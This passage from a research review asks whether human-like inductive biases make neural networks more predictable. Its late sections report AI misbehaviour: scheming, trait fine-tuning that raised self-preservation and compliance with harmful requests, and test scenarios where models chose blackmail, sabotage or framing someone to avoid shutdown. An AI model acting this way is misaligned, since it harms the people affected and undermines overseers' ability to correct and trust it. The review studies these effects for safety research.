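A network can also acquire a child-like bias without anyone intending it. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested 15 copies of an image classifier called Inception with photographs of objects from experiments on children. Each copy saw a new object, one object that matched it in shape and another that matched it in colour. The new object was given the name of whichever match the network represented as more similar to it.

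All 15 copies favoured shape over colour, choosing it 63% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. This does not conflict with the texture bias that Geirhos and Michaelis found, because the alternative here was colour, not texture. The copies classified ordinary photographs almost equally well, and their accuracy was almost unrelated to the strength of their shape bias. A single copy's bias also rose and fell during training, by up to three times the standard deviation between copies.

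The test by Ritter and colleagues is too small to firmly support their conclusion that the bias varies greatly between seeds. It had 50 sets of pictures, so one different choice changes a score by 2 percentage points. If every copy of the model had the same 63% chance of choosing shape each time, the scores would vary by luck alone with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, more than the researchers observed. This estimate is rough because it treats the sets as independent and equally hard. The copies made different choices, but the results don't clearly show that some had a stronger bias than others. An observer could have predicted that a new copy would favor shape overall, but would have had much less success predicting its choice for a particular object.

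Ritter and colleagues suggest that the bias can vary because training rewards correct labels, not a preference for shape. If so, a bias that designers train for directly should be more dependable. They also propose training several copies and keeping one with the desired bias. They built a second network on top of each classifier to learn new names from one example, and each second network had the same bias as its classifier.

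### Copies that settle on opposite rules

Grammar allows a cleaner test, because researchers can write training data that fit exactly two rules. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. English speakers do this by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which requires knowing the sentence's structure. A simpler rule is to move whichever auxiliary comes first.

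Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the same question. But from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the English rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the simpler rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, and every copy scored 100% on new questions that also fitted both.

The networks also practised copying statements, and the rule they learned depended on those statements. Most of the 50 copies of the network learned the English rule when the statements included clauses in the middle, such as "who doesn't sing", but none of the 50 did when the statements had no such clauses.

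Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome depend on the seed. Some copies settled on one rule and scored either 0% or 100% on questions that separate the rules. Others kept switching. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in accuracy from one saved version of the network to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|

Here Acc_t is the accuracy at saved version t, and |T| is the number of versions.

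If half of the settled copies followed each rule, their average score would be 50%, though no single copy would score 50%. Before training, an observer's best forecast that a given copy would follow a particular rule would be 0.5, for a Brier score of 0.25. After training, the observer could find out which rule a settled copy followed by asking it one well-chosen question. If a copy kept switching between rules, the answer might no longer hold for the next saved version.

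Similar splits occur in vision. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* reports on networks that judge whether two shapes are the same.

In that paper (2023), the copies of each network started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of their training examples. For each of the two best networks, one or two of the five copies did much worse than the rest on all three sets of unfamiliar pictures.

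### Agreement from varied data

Qin and colleagues then varied the number of different sentence structures in the copied statements. With fewer than 5, the networks memorized those structures and could not handle others. With 5 to 20, the networks were unstable. With 50 or more, they reliably settled on the English rule. So adding variety can make training less predictable at first, then more predictable as more is added.

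They found the same pattern with data that favoured the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary, which English speakers don't use. Only 1% of these statements had a clause in the middle, but increasing the variety within that 1% made the copies settle on the simpler rule. This is good evidence for the sceptics' claim that copies can agree without being human-like, although the copies were small networks with a vocabulary of 72 words.

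In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested variety with the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus and colleagues had played to babies. Each network saw one complete pattern and the first two items of another, and had to supply the missing third item. In some training sets, each item appeared only as an A or only as a B, so a network could succeed by memorizing each item's role. Li and Webb then reversed these roles.

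Networks trained this way on only 100 different items did well on ordinary tests but failed a test that reversed the roles. Networks trained on a much larger set of items passed both. A plain network without attention, the mechanism that lets transformers compare items in a sequence, showed the same pattern. So varied data could produce rule-like behaviour even in a network that isn't designed for rules.

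Li and Webb also looked for the rule inside the networks. They replaced the internal signal for one pattern with the signal for the other and counted how often the answer changed to match. With 100 items, it changed to match 5% of the time after training on two rules and 95% after training on ten. But they trained only three to five copies in each condition, so the study is better evidence of what varied data produce on average than of how closely copies agree.

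### With and without an added bias

Measuring how much scores vary between training runs takes many runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from n runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 35% with five runs and 10% with 50.

DeepMind's PLATO experiment is the closest to a direct test of a child-like bias. Building in objects made scores vary much less between runs on three of five tests, but each network had only five runs. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a bias taken from geometry. It tested a network with a built-in symmetry, so that transforming its input transformed its output in a matching way, against one that had to learn this from data. Both had to guide the pushing of a block, with five runs each.

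In unfamiliar conditions, the ordinary network's error grew by 9.6 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0 across training runs. The symmetric network's error did not reliably grow, and the standard deviation of the change was 1.6. But the final errors varied more between runs of the symmetric network (2.9 degrees) than between runs of the ordinary one (1.6). The built-in symmetry therefore made the change in error more consistent, but not the final error. Five runs are too few to be confident about either difference.

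Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, asked whether a shared bias makes different network designs perform alike. They meta-trained four kinds of network on simple logical concepts, such as "blue and small", then showed each network five examples of a new concept. Across seven combinations of design and input format, average accuracy ranged from 82% to 86%, compared with 64% to 73% without meta-training.

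The result reversed on a task far from the practice tasks. The networks had to learn the remainder after dividing by some number, and the practice tasks used divisors from 1 to 20. On divisors from 21 to 40, the average squared error of the meta-trained networks ranged from 60 to 99, compared with 46 to 60 for ordinary networks after ten training steps. The shared bias had made the designs both less accurate and less alike. One network that the researchers examined kept producing curves like those in the practice tasks, even when they clearly didn't fit the examples. These ranges show variation between designs, not seeds, but they suggest that agreement near the practice tasks may not extend to more distant ones.

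McCoy and Griffiths trained 40 networks with the distilled prior and 40 without it, enough to compare seeds. Their plots show the range across runs, but their analysis compares average scores, which cannot show whether two networks make the same predictions. The 40 meta-trained networks are public, so other researchers could check this. Well and colleagues tested one of them, chosen at random, and found that it lost count in long strings. They expect the others to behave similarly, but their experiment does not show whether the others fail at the same length.

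The main results for MLC and the visual diet do not settle the matter either, because they come from single runs.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies compares models with a child-like bias to models with an equally strong bias that children lack and to models with no added bias. An experiment could do this using invented objects, like the dax, that vary in shape, texture and colour.

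Researchers would meta-train three groups of networks on the same number of naming tasks. Names would follow shape in the first group's tasks and texture in the second's. In the third group's tasks, names would follow shape, texture and colour equally often, which would give the networks practice at naming without favouring any one feature. Every network would then learn the same new names from objects whose shape, texture and colour always went together, so naming by any of the three would fit the examples.

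The two biases would need to be equally strong. Researchers could adjust the meta-training until the shape group followed shape, and the texture group followed texture, on 90% of a set of objects where shape and texture conflict. They would also match all three groups for accuracy on ordinary tests, since copies may disagree simply because they are poorly trained. Matching the strength of the biases makes the two biased groups similar on the conflict objects by design, so the test has to use other inputs, such as drawings, partly hidden objects and scenes in which a new word could name a familiar or an unfamiliar thing.

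Fifty seeds per group would give a reasonable estimate of the spread. Each seed should control both the meta-training and the later learning, because the bias may already differ between networks when they acquire it. Running the experiment once with narrow training data and once with varied data would take 300 small networks in total. The main measure would be how often two networks in the same group give different answers to the same input. Accuracy alone would not be enough. Cacioli's 120 runs all scored close to 50% on new nouns, but two networks that guess at random would also score 50% and agree only half the time.

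If runs agreed equally well within the shape and texture groups, and better than within the third group, the strength of a bias would matter, but not whether it resembles a child's. Greater agreement within the shape group, especially on tasks unrelated to naming, would support the idea that child-like biases carry over. If varied data made all three groups equally consistent, designers would have little reason to add a bias to make models more predictable.

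The first outcome seems most likely on inputs close to the training tasks, because Qin and colleagues' networks could learn either rule. On inputs further from those tasks, results on the remainder task suggest that neither bias may help much.

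## Whether people can foresee and steer a more human-like model

Agreement between training runs helps people predict a model only if they know what the runs will agree on. The argument from shared biases assumes that people already know this when a model generalizes as they do. To test that assumption, researchers need to measure how closely a model resembles people and also collect forecasts from people who haven't seen the model's answers. They have mostly studied the two separately.

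### Measuring what a model finds similar

Representational alignment is how closely a model's similarity judgments match people's. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, define it using questions of the form "Is object i more like object j than like object k?" Alignment is the share of all such questions about a set of objects that the model and people answer in the same way. For example, someone who goes by shape would say that a blue fuzzy ball is more like a red smooth ball than like a blue fuzzy cube, while someone who goes by colour would choose the cube.

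A vision network represents each picture as a point in a space with many dimensions, so researchers can work out its answers from the distances between points. They can also ask people to rate how similar each pair of pictures is and correlate these ratings with the network's similarities.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering such questions. If the student would disagree with a share ε of the answers, each answer gives the student C bits of useful information:

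C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

With no disagreement, C is 1. When ε is 0.1, C falls to 0.53, so the student needs almost twice as many answers. When ε is 0.5, the answers are useless. But when ε is 0.9, C is 0.53 again, because a student who knows that nine in ten answers are reversed can flip them all. The theory therefore predicts that models learn best from a few examples when alignment is high or low. It also fits the sceptics' claim that any known bias would do, since consistent disagreement is as informative as consistent agreement to someone who knows about it.

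To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision networks with over 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. Networks with high or low alignment were better at few-shot learning (learning new categories from a few examples each) than those in between. The table shows a similar pattern for accuracy on three sets of unusual pictures, with alignment measured by the correlation with people's ratings. Each figure is an average over five networks.

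| Test pictures | Most aligned | Closest to average alignment | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most classifiers | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

The most aligned networks were the most robust, but robustness did not rise steadily with alignment. A slight difference in alignment between two networks was therefore not enough to predict which would be more robust.

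The relationship is also weaker than the table suggests. Across all 491 networks, distance from average alignment in either direction correlated only weakly with accuracy on these pictures (0.11 to 0.24). The test also matches the theory only loosely, because the theory puts the lowest point at 50% agreement, while the test put it at the networks' average alignment. Alignment predicted few-shot learning less well for pictures of clothing, and even less well for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures used to measure alignment.

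### Training a network on people's judgements

Networks that differ in alignment usually differ in other ways too, so changing the alignment of an existing network is a stronger test. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this with a method called AligNet.

The researchers began with a dataset in which people had picked the odd one out of three pictures. They adjusted the representations of a large vision network, the teacher, to match both people's choices and their uncertainty. The teacher then judged sets of three ImageNet pictures, which produced far more judgements than people could have supplied. Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

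The students became much more human-like on a new set of odd-one-out questions. When the three pictures showed broadly different things, the original networks matched most people's choice 36% to 57% of the time, and the students matched it 66% to 69% of the time. Guessing would give 33%. Someone who correctly worked out what most people would choose, and predicted that a student would choose the same, would therefore be right about two-thirds of the time. The students also tended to be less certain on questions that people answered slowly. The correlation was about 0.5 for these broad comparisons, up from at most 0.18 before the training, so a person's hesitation became a better clue to the network's uncertainty.

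This is direct evidence that training can make human judgement a better guide to a network's behaviour. But the new questions were of the same kind as those used to train the teacher, and the researchers did not ask people to predict how the students would behave on other tasks.

They did find that the students were more accurate on other tasks. With one labelled picture per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It also improved when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of a category, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that most classifiers get wrong. One original network had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their texture, colour or background. After the training, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

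Networks first trained in different ways also came to organize pictures much more similarly. This should make it easier to predict one network's behavior from another's, but training them all to copy any single teacher might have a similar effect, even if that teacher were not human-like.

Both studies use adults' similarity judgements, so they don't show what would happen with children's biases. Judging similarity also differs from extending a name, and children who favour shape when extending a name don't always do so in other tasks. A network could therefore match adults' similarity judgements without having a child's shape bias. Neither study tests mutual exclusivity. AligNet may make networks more like babies in one respect, since it strengthened the distinction between living and non-living things, and two-month-olds' brains already respond differently to animate and inanimate things.

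### New names that stretch too far

The study by Tür and colleagues is closer to the children's experiments because it tests how far models and adults extend a new name. Their Novel Visual References Dataset has 19,176 images based on 90 visual concepts, each with a made-up name. The concepts include familiar things, hybrids such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and completely invented objects. The researchers changed each picture in 11 ways, such as removing parts, deforming the shape or altering the texture, in up to 20 increasingly severe steps.

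The study's 30 adults and five vision-language models rated from 1 to 7 whether an original picture and an altered one could have the same name. The adults gave 2,400 ratings of 800 pairs. Across different kinds and strengths of change, the rank correlation between people's average ratings and a model's ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. People and models were both most sensitive to changes in the object's structure.

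But the models kept applying names that people no longer accepted. Halfway through the steps, people's average rating for objects with missing parts or deformed shapes had fallen below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models still gave ratings between 4 (neutral) and 6 (agree). By the last step, people also rated altered versions of invented objects about two points lower than altered versions of familiar ones, while the models rated both about the same.

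The high correlation alone could easily mislead a forecaster. Suppose they would not call a badly deformed object a dax, so they give a model a 10% chance of accepting the name. If the model accepts it, the forecast gets a very poor Brier score of 0.81. The correlation measures whether people and models rank the changes in the same order, but the forecaster also needs to know at what point each stops accepting the name.

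The forecaster could partly correct this mistake by looking at some of the model's ratings, which are two or three points more generous, and adjusting for the difference. The correction would work less well within some kinds of change. For deformed shapes alone, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.79, and for changed backgrounds from −0.25 to 0.75, although each was calculated from only eight averages.

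A model's agreement with people on one task was also a poor predictor of its behavior on another. GPT-4o mini's ratings had the highest overall correlation with people's ratings, but a correlation of only 0.29 with how often the model used the new name when asked to name the altered picture.

The generous ratings may come partly from a general tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues gave one model, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of completely different objects. It most often answered 3, but for 30% of the pairs it answered 6, which meant agreeing that both objects could have the same name. The study also gave the adults unrelated pairs, as attention checks, and they rejected the shared name every time. All five models are now old, so the gap may differ in size for current ones.

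### When people forecast a model

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) first asked people to make their own decisions about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategy. Participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a human user in the same situations, and earned a bonus if they came close to its average choice.

In every situation, the average forecast was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. People's forecasts also followed their own preferences, so a person who took more risks expected the model to take more risks. The researchers describe both errors with a simple model, which can be written as:

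forecast = ā + ρ(a − ā) + rb

Here a is what the forecaster would choose, ā is the average human choice, and b is the difference between the model's choice and ā. The number ρ measures how much people project their own preferences onto the model, and r measures how much of the real difference they anticipate. A perfect forecaster has ρ = 0 and r = 1. Subtracting the model's actual choice, ā + b, gives the forecaster's error:

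error = ρ(a − ā) − (1 − r)b

Suppose people invest 60 out of 100 on average, the forecaster would invest 80, and the model invests 90. With invented values of ρ = 0.3 and r = 0.2, the forecast is 60 + (0.3 × 20) + (0.2 × 30) = 72, which is 18 too low. If the model invested 60, like the average person, the forecast would be 66, only 6 too high. Making the model's choices more human-like shrinks b and removes one source of error, but people still project their own preferences onto the model.

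This supports the argument from shared biases. Another version of the experiment also supports it: people predicted other people's choices substantially more accurately than they predicted GPT-4o's. They projected their own preferences onto other people and GPT-4o about equally. Experience with AI did not noticeably improve their forecasts. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o and may choose more as people expect. He and colleagues think people will keep projecting their own preferences whatever the model does.

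Their theory also explains how making a model more human-like can do harm. Suppose a person with average preferences would lose b² by letting the model decide but expects to lose only (rb)², where r is 0.4, and would lose 3 by deciding alone. If b is 5, the person expects to lose 4 by delegating and so decides alone. If developers make the model more human-like, so that b is 4, the expected loss falls to 2.56 and the person delegates. The person then loses 16 instead of 3, because the model is still less human-like than it seems.

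People also use a model's answer to one question to predict how well it will answer another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers trained BERT to predict when people would change their estimates, and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight language models.

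GPT-4's answers fitted these expectations best for someone willing to use a model whenever it seemed more than 50% likely to be right, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For someone who required 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest of the eight models. The differences were small (0.379, against 0.392 for the best model), so this is only weak evidence that more capable models mislead cautious users more.

The individual failures are easier to interpret. People who saw Llama-2 correctly track the positions of football players expected it to answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that one wrong. According to He and colleagues, Vafa's team also found that people were good at this kind of generalization when the answers came from another person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people similarly expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after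 seeing evidence that they were not.

People therefore seem to predict AI models' behavior partly as if the models were human, and this approach is more accurate for actual humans. But none of these experiments compared predictions for two models that differed only in how human-like they were. People also have much more practice with other people, which could explain part of the difference in accuracy.

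### Steering with words

A designer who can't fully foresee a model's behaviour may still be able to change it. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tried to change the shape bias of vision-language models without retraining them. They used the pictures in which shape and texture conflict, and replaced a neutral question with instructions such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." They also had a language model write new prompts repeatedly, using the scores of its earlier ones.

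With a neutral prompt, InternVL-Chat 1.1 chose shape over texture 68% of the time. The most effective prompts raised this to 72% or lowered it to 49%. People nearly always choose shape, so the prompts could make the model much less human-like but only slightly more human-like. People's shape bias is also only partly steerable. When participants in an earlier experiment were told to ignore shape and name the texture, their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

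The model named either the shape or the texture about as often as before, so the prompts did not simply make it worse at recognizing things. But the researchers chose the prompts using the same pictures they used to measure the effect, so the range could be smaller on new pictures. They also did not test whether changing the shape bias with a prompt would affect accuracy on ordinary photographs.

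Changing the pictures had a larger effect. Adding noise raised the model's shape bias to 92%, and cutting the pictures into small shuffled squares lowered it to 6%. Both changes made the model less accurate because they destroyed information. Adjusting the visual diet's settings can also change the bias a lot, but this requires training a new network.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on seven other conflicts. Each picture combined two or three objects, for example by placing them side by side or writing the name of one across a photograph of another. The table shows how often people and models chose the object indicated by the cue that the prompt was written to favour. The ranges cover four models, except in the last column, which covers two.

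| Cue to favour | People, neutral question | Models, neutral prompt | Models, targeted prompt | Models, learned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 51% | 47–72% | 100% | 99% |
| Written word | 33% | 7–43% | about 99% | 98% |
| Background | 41% | 45–48% | 54–68% | 97% |
| Fine detail | 21% | 40–58% | 48–67% | 87–99% |
| Red channel | 20% | 29–33% | 28–33% | 29–45% |
| Wave amplitude | 3% | under 1% | 0–4% | under 1% |

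Amplitude is the strength of the waves that make up a picture. Phase, the competing cue, is how those waves line up, and it carries most of what people and models recognize.

How well a prompt worked had little to do with how human-like the model was. Prompts could hardly change the models' reliance on phase, which was where they most resembled people, but could almost completely control how often they followed written words, which varied widely between models. A prompt's success depended more on whether the researchers could easily recover information about a cue from the model's internal signals. Larger models in the one family tested were also easier to steer.

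Examples steered models much less well than instructions did. Five examples chosen to make one model favour the bottom of a picture did so, but five chosen to make it favour the top also pushed it toward the bottom, almost as strongly. When models were asked to explain examples in which the written word was the right answer, they identified the rule 74% to 100% of the time but followed it in only 3% to 35% of cases, so predictions based on their explanations would usually have been wrong.

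The prompts also had side effects. When prompted to use amplitude, models named the amplitude object in 2.2% of answers, up from 0.3%, but they named neither object in 28.6%, up from 4.1%. A designer who looked only at answers naming one of the two objects would have missed most of the change.

To go further, the researchers trained 32 extra inputs, called steering tokens, and added them to the picture's internal representation while leaving the model's weights unchanged. These worked well for background and fine detail. But for red, green, blue and amplitude, one model began to name objects that were not in the picture, doing so in 12% to 64% of its answers. Penalizing such answers more heavily reduced this to about 5% or 6% but also weakened the steering.

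### Steering with descriptions and programs

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tried to give networks human-like biases during training, rather than by prompting a trained model. Their networks uncovered patterns of red and white tiles on a 4-by-4 board, receiving a reward for each red tile and a penalty for each white one. A network whose biases suited the patterns would uncover few white tiles.

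To make boards that reflect people's expectations, the researchers hid one tile and asked a person which colour would make the board follow a very simple rule. The next person saw the result with a different tile hidden, and so on. The researchers then trained a small network on these boards to fill in missing tiles, and used it to generate control boards that had similar statistics but whose tiles people had not chosen.

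People did better on the human-made boards than on the control boards. A network trained only on human-made boards still did better on the control boards, so training on patterns that people find natural was not enough to give it people's biases.

Kumar and colleagues then gave the network a second task during training, which was to predict a numerical summary of a description of the board:

total loss = playing loss + c × prediction loss

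The number c sets how much the second task matters. People wrote some of the descriptions, using phrases like "an axe" or mentioning an uneven U shape. Other descriptions listed the row and column of every red tile. The researchers also used short programs that draw the boards. One version of the program-writing system could save useful sequences of steps and reuse them, while another could use only basic steps.

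Networks trained with people's descriptions improved on new human-made boards and became worse on control boards (p = 0.021). Like people, they now did better on the human-made boards than on the control boards. So did networks trained with programs that had reusable parts. Networks trained with lists of tile positions, or trained to reproduce the whole board, did not show this difference, although they also improved on human-made boards. With the basic programs, the difference between the two sets of boards was not statistically significant.

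These comparisons suggest that the abstract ideas in the descriptions, such as lines and shapes, mattered, and not just the extra training task. The model's worse performance on control boards is part of the intended change if the designer wants it to copy people, who also find those boards harder. If the designer wants it to play well on any board, the worse performance is an unwanted side effect, though a foreseeable one, because expecting some patterns makes a learner worse at others.

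Kumar and colleagues also used a coarse test of resemblance, which compared how many white tiles people and networks uncovered on each set of boards, not which tiles they chose. Two players can uncover the same number of white tiles in different places, so a person watching one of the more human-like networks might still be unable to guess its next move.

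## Whether the argument extends to the conduct of language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that name objects, complete patterns or learn small languages. Developers of language models also need to know whether a model will be honest, accept correction or seek power in situations unlike its training. A preference for shape over texture may be no help in predicting this conduct. If so, the case for human-like biases would need separate evidence about a model's character.

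### Learning honesty as people do

*Human inductive biases*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that about four full-time staff are working on that case. They hope to work out how people learn trust, honesty and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), so that future AI systems might learn these traits too. This would require a theory of learning that covers both people and machines.

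Pang looked for such a theory in the free energy principle, Karl Friston's proposal that brains work to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. In *Investigating intersection between mathematical models of human and machine learning*, Pang calls the project's aim an "alignment moonshot". Pang completed the project in 2026 with funding from the British research agency ARIA.

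A learning bias might affect which lesson a child draws from getting into trouble. A child caught lying about a broken vase could conclude that lying is wrong, or only that getting caught is bad. Both lessons fit what happened, just as "same shape" and "same colour" both fit the blue fuzzy ball. If people have a bias that favours the first lesson, designers of language models would like to know what it is.

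But people also learn to lie, and some lie much more than others. A network that learned exactly as people do could therefore turn out honest or dishonest, and an observer would still have to find out which. Honesty may also depend on living among people who remember lies and punish them, which a theory of learning would not cover.

The programme's listed outputs include the AligNet study of vision networks, but that study did not test honesty or anything close to it.

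### Whether "inductive bias" is the right level

Some people in AI safety doubt that research on inductive bias is of much use for understanding conduct. In machine learning, the term usually refers to low-level preferences, such as a preference for small weights or smooth functions. Scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, involves beliefs, plans and an idea of who is watching. Nobody knows how to derive claims about scheming from claims about weights, so a theory of low-level preferences may be useless for predicting scheming.

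A partial reply is that the definition of inductive bias does not specify a level. It also covers whatever leads a model to follow its developers' intent rather than only behave well when it might be observed. UK AISI uses the term in this broad sense.

However, the definition alone doesn't help anyone make a forecast. The better reply is that researchers can study biases directly at the level of traits and values, and work out the connection to weights later. Any theory they develop will have to be consistent with the low-level ones.

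Some evidence suggests that biases at this level exist and that designers can install them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between a language model's general pretraining and its alignment training. In this stage they trained the model on artificial documents discussing its specification, the developer's account of how it should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. The documents acted as a prior that the later training did not override.

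This answers the objection about levels but gives little support to the argument from children's biases, because the bias came from documents about values, not from anything like a preference for shape. Extending the argument from shapes to values would still require the conjecture that a model that is human-like on one task will be human-like on others.

### Twenty-four traits, moved one at a time

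If that conjecture held for today's language models, human psychology should be a good guide to how their traits change together. The most direct test so far is an experiment by Hunter and colleagues on 24 traits, including honesty and humility, cooperation, power-seeking, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and self-preservation. For each trait, they prepared 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, and used another language model to score every answer from 0 to 100.

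They tried to raise each trait in four ways: describing it in a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions; putting eight examples in the prompt; fine-tuning the model on 50 example answers; and using reinforcement learning with the trait's score as the reward. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before it was trained as an assistant, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They tested ten of the twelve combinations of method and model.

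The researchers then measured spillover, the change in trait B after an attempt to raise trait A:

S(A → B) = z_B(after) − z_B(before)

z_B = (1/σ_B) × average of ln(q / (1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5) / 101

Here s is the score of one answer, and the average runs over the test questions for B. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, where scores have little room to move. For example, a rise from 1 to 11 in every answer's score counts about four times as much as a rise from 20 to 30. Dividing by σ_B, the standard deviation of the stretched scores, allows comparisons between traits.

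The next table shows how well various forecasts ranked the side effects of fine-tuning.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait on the same model | 0.58 |
| Average side effects of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait on the same model | 0.42 |
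| Claude Opus 5.5, given no theory to follow | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on answers meant to show no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The effect of B on A, used to predict the effect of A on B | 0.18 |

The best forecast requires someone to have already done the same training on another model. Using a system prompt requires no training and still gives a fairly good forecast.

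The third row is more surprising, because that forecast does not depend on which trait the researchers were trying to raise. Fine-tuning tended to push a given model in the same direction whichever trait they targeted. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, usually became more likely to claim sentience and comply with harmful requests, and showed less concern for the user. These shifts closely matched the differences between the model and its base version (correlation 0.88). Fine-tuning seems to have undone part of the training that made the model an assistant, so an observer would have learned more from the model's training history than from the psychology of the trait.

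### Where human psychology failed

To get a forecast from human psychology, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a summary of findings on personality, such as the tendency of narcissistic people to seek power. Claude used these findings to make a prediction for every pair of traits. The forecast was somewhat better for the pairs most strongly linked in people, where the correlation was 0.41.

Its success also depended on the trait. Correlations were between 0.49 and 0.71 for effects on narcissism, power-seeking, claims of superintelligence and compliance with harmful requests, but −0.14 for self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues attributed such failures to traits that have no clear human counterpart. This failure matters for safety because apparently harmless training raised self-preservation more often than any other worrying trait. Fine-tuning models to claim sentience raised self-preservation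 by 1.10 on average, the largest effect of this kind.

In people, cooperativeness goes with agreeableness and concern for others, but fine-tuning for cooperation lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each, and raised punitiveness by 0.62 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. Across all of cooperation's side effects, the human-based forecast correlated at −0.44 with the results, so a developer would have done better by predicting the opposite.

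Some of these changes may have little to do with cooperation. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on other traits also raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average and lowered care for the user by 0.99. The example answers may also have taught something besides cooperation, since ordinary text seldom shows one trait in isolation. Even so, a developer who expected cooperation training to make a model kinder would have been wrong, and compliance with harmful requests rose in all three models.

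The results for honesty show a different weakness in the forecast. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly the predicted 0.60. However, honesty and humility barely changed after training for narcissism (−0.08) or for power-seeking (−0.04, against a prediction of −0.74). Training one trait can change another without the reverse being true, and a correlation can't represent this because it is the same in both directions.

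### What this says about child-like biases

Hunter and colleagues found that existing language models resemble people only loosely in how their traits correlate. Someone who believes in shared biases could reasonably reply that such biases are meant to make the resemblance closer. The study did not give any model a child's biases, so its results can't show whether doing so would help.

The comparison with people is also imperfect. The human findings describe differences between people, in that more cooperative people also tend to be more agreeable, whereas the experiment measured what happens when one model changes. A fairer comparison would use studies that trained people to cooperate and then measured their other traits, since such training might not make people more agreeable either.

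Even the modest success of the human-based forecast may not be due to models learning as people do. Under the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026, a language model learns many characters from human writing, and later training selects among them. A model could then reproduce links between human traits because its training text contains them, whatever its inductive biases. Hunter and colleagues consider this account partly right, but it does not explain why fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait have different side effects.

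The results fit the sceptics' view better, since the models were fairly consistent with one another but not very human-like. In all three models, 19 of the traits fell into much the same three clusters. One cluster, for example, grouped power-seeking with narcissism, sycophancy and risk-seeking. An observer who knew these clusters could use them to make predictions without any theory of human personality. But the researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of what seemed unpredictable may be variation between runs.

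A direct test would be to take language models with and without a child-like bias, fine-tune them for the same traits, and compare how well human-based forecasts work for each. If the forecasts were no better for the child-like model, there would be little reason to expect biases about words and objects to make conduct more predictable.

### When character training carries over

Developers already try to shape how a model behaves in situations its training data doesn't cover, though they seldom have children's learning in mind. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why some of Anthropic's attempts carried over to new situations and others did not. They used fictional scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, often to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. Before further training, Claude Sonnet 4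 took the bad option 22% of the time.

The table shows the effect of training on different data. Tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text.

| Training data | Tokens | Bad option taken |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour and ethical reasons for it | about 30 million | about 3% |
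| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice to users worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. An observer might have expected the test-like scenarios to work best, because in the advice the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit. Training on test-like scenarios reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have been too optimistic.

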